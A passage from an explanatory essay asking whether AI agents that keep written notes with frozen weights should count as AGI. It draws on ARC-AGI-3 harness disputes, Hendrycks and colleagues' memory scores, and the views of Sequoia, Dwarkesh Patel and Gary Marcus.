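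They also tested whether a log helps from one attempt to the next. In NetHack, a dungeon game that ends for good when the player dies, the agent played five games in a row and kept its log throughout. It scored up to 2.2 times as much as the same agent without a log.

Agents that learn through files also do well outside the public games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 ARC Prize competition that ran an open model on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent recorded confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Some of its weights came from earlier reinforcement learning, but it didn't train on the test games.

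### Does the model or the harness earn the score?

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, its official leaderboard excluded custom harnesses. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build a system around it. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a harness made by hand for one known game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game.

OpenAI objected in July that the official harness was holding its models back. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied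 that it uses the same settings for every vendor to keep the comparison fair.

In September ARC Prize began to publish both kinds of result. Its Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on unpublished games:

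| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The weights are the same in both columns, but Astra scored more than a third lower with its own notes alone than when its reasoning was preserved too. Astra invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects and the order of moves, which ARC Prize found more precise than other models' notes. Even these notes evidently left out something the model needed.

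The gap remained with newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with it and 49.8% without it. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result in the Standard harness, 81.2%.

People often mix up the two set-ups when they compare models. Many reports of Astra's release compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

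The two sides disagree about what makes a comparison with humans fair. ARC Prize says a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. But the human testers kept their thoughts from one move to the next, which is an argument for the Provider Adapter. PRO-LONG also lets the agent write programs and take notes, which the testers couldn't do. ARC Prize therefore treats scores in that harness as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

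The example of the handmade harness is a weaker objection to PRO-LONG, whose prompt is only about 30 lines long. In their version, Wu and colleagues used one prompt for all 25 games, so a model still has to discover each game's rules itself, and some can't. The small model Qwen3.8-27B scored between 6.78% and 8.39%, while Opus 5 never scored below 96%.

The score can't be divided neatly between the model and the harness, because how much each contributes depends on the other. We can measure how much a particular change to the harness helps a particular model, but the same change might help another model more or less. Whether to credit the model or the whole agent with general intelligence depends on how we define the term.

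Matching human efficiency on these games doesn't settle the matter either. Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, praising the model for solving new environments and for "how efficiently it learns to do so". Here "learns" refers to a change in behaviour, since the weights were frozen. But ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and clear goals while the real world is open-ended. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its next benchmark, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

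### A score of zero for storing memories

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a broader test in October 2025. Their paper *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and gave each a weight of 10%. The results for two models include these:

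| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| **Total for all ten** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero on storing memories, which here means continually learning new information. A model that stays at zero on this ability can't score above 90% overall, however good it is at everything else.

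Hendrycks and colleagues expected the objection that models can already use long contexts and search. They call such methods "capability contortions", meaning that a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. A very long context uses working memory in place of long-term memory, which takes a lot of computation and doesn't work for weeks of accumulated experience. Searching outside documents hides the fact that the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training and has no lasting memory of its own experiences that it can update.

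They suggest that a real solution might be a module that continually adjusts the model's weights, such as a LoRA adapter. But an adapter may not avoid the problem they describe. Self-Direction, for example, has to search for the right adapter much as a harness searches for a note. If the adapter and the note are equally hard to find and equally useful, it would be odd to count only the adapter as memory because it changes the model's weights and the note is text.

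Experiments from 2026 suggest that the score of zero still fits a bare model but is too low for some complete agents. Auto memory helped all ten models in Apple's simulated workdays, so those agents did carry useful information between sessions. In Continual-ARC, though, most harnesses saved little until someone told the agent in detail what to store. The score should therefore be above zero but well below an adult's if files count as memory, and it should stay at zero if they don't, however well an agent uses them.

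### Investors, forecasters and sceptics

In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, declared in *2026: This is AGI* that AGI had arrived. They define it as the ability to figure things out, which they say takes knowledge, reasoning, and the ability to keep trying until something works. Models get the knowledge from pretraining, and Grady and Huang say coding agents had recently gained the ability to keep trying. In their main example, an agent looks for someone to hire, drops searches that lead nowhere, and finds a good candidate in about half an hour.

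Sequoia has invested in OpenAI and in companies that sell agents, so it has a financial interest in the claim. Its definition also does not require an agent to improve with experience, so one that took as long to find the hundredth candidate as the first would still qualify.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considered improvement through experience essential. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he argued that people are valuable employees less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, learn from their failures and become more efficient. A model, he argued, has only the abilities it comes with, and users can do little except rewrite the prompt.

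Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom leaves at the first mistake, after which the teacher writes instructions for the next. Even the best instructions would not enable a student to play well at the first attempt. Patel also described how Claude Code undid an optimization they had worked out together, because compaction had removed the reason for it. Patel expected written summaries to work better in programming, which consists mostly of text, than in other jobs. At the time, Patel saw an even chance that AI would learn on the job as well as a person does by 2032.

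Continual-ARC gives some support to the factual claim behind the saxophone argument, that text can't convey certain skills. A stronger model's letter of advice didn't help a weaker one with new puzzles, although training did. But the models were small, and most office work is more like Patel's programming example than like playing an instrument.

In November 2026 Patel announced a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is evidence about what models can do and how fast they are improving, so it doesn't show that notes have become a good substitute for learning on the job. The forecast can be right even if agents continue to learn poorly from experience, as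 long as new models arrive often enough.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, remains sceptical. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive and takes its symbolic notes on ARC-AGI-3 as support for a long-held view that AI needs explicit models of the world. But Marcus says nobody knows how robust this ability is, and expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, where answers are harder to check. OpenAI's leaders had spoken of AGI after tests by Knoop's organization, but Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet" (quoted in TNW).

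OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A puzzle score provides little evidence that a system meets this definition, and so does the place where an agent stores its memories. OpenAI tests such work with GDPval, but EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that the company had published no GDPval result for Astra.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

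One way to tell is to suppose everybody accepts the same experimental results and see who still disagrees. The table applies the main definitions to an agent with a frozen model and written notes.

| Definition of AGI | Does it matter where the memory is? | What remains to be found out |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoia: can figure things out | No | How often agents succeed without help |
| ARC Prize: acquires any human skill as efficiently as a human | No, but how much help the harness may give is in dispute | Whether efficiency in closed games extends to open-ended tasks |
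| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches an educated adult in ten abilities | Yes, if files only hide a gap | How much agents retain, and for how long |
| OpenAI: outperforms humans at most valuable work | No | Performance across whole occupations |

Grady and Huang's definition of AGI doesn't require improvement, so they could agree with Patel's 2025 essay that agents hardly improve with practice and still call them AGI. More data wouldn't resolve the disagreement over whether agents are AGI. The dispute over Otto is similar, since Adams and Aizawa accept that he finds the museum.

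Marcus and OpenAI, by contrast, disagree about how well the newest models handle work that has no clear rules, which can be tested. People also disagree about whether notes are enough for learning a job, and that can be tested too. A researcher could give an agent the same job for several months, let it keep its files, and then compare it with a memory-wiped copy and with a person who started on the same day. Apple's test covers 30 days of simulated work and includes the memory-wiped copy, but not the person.
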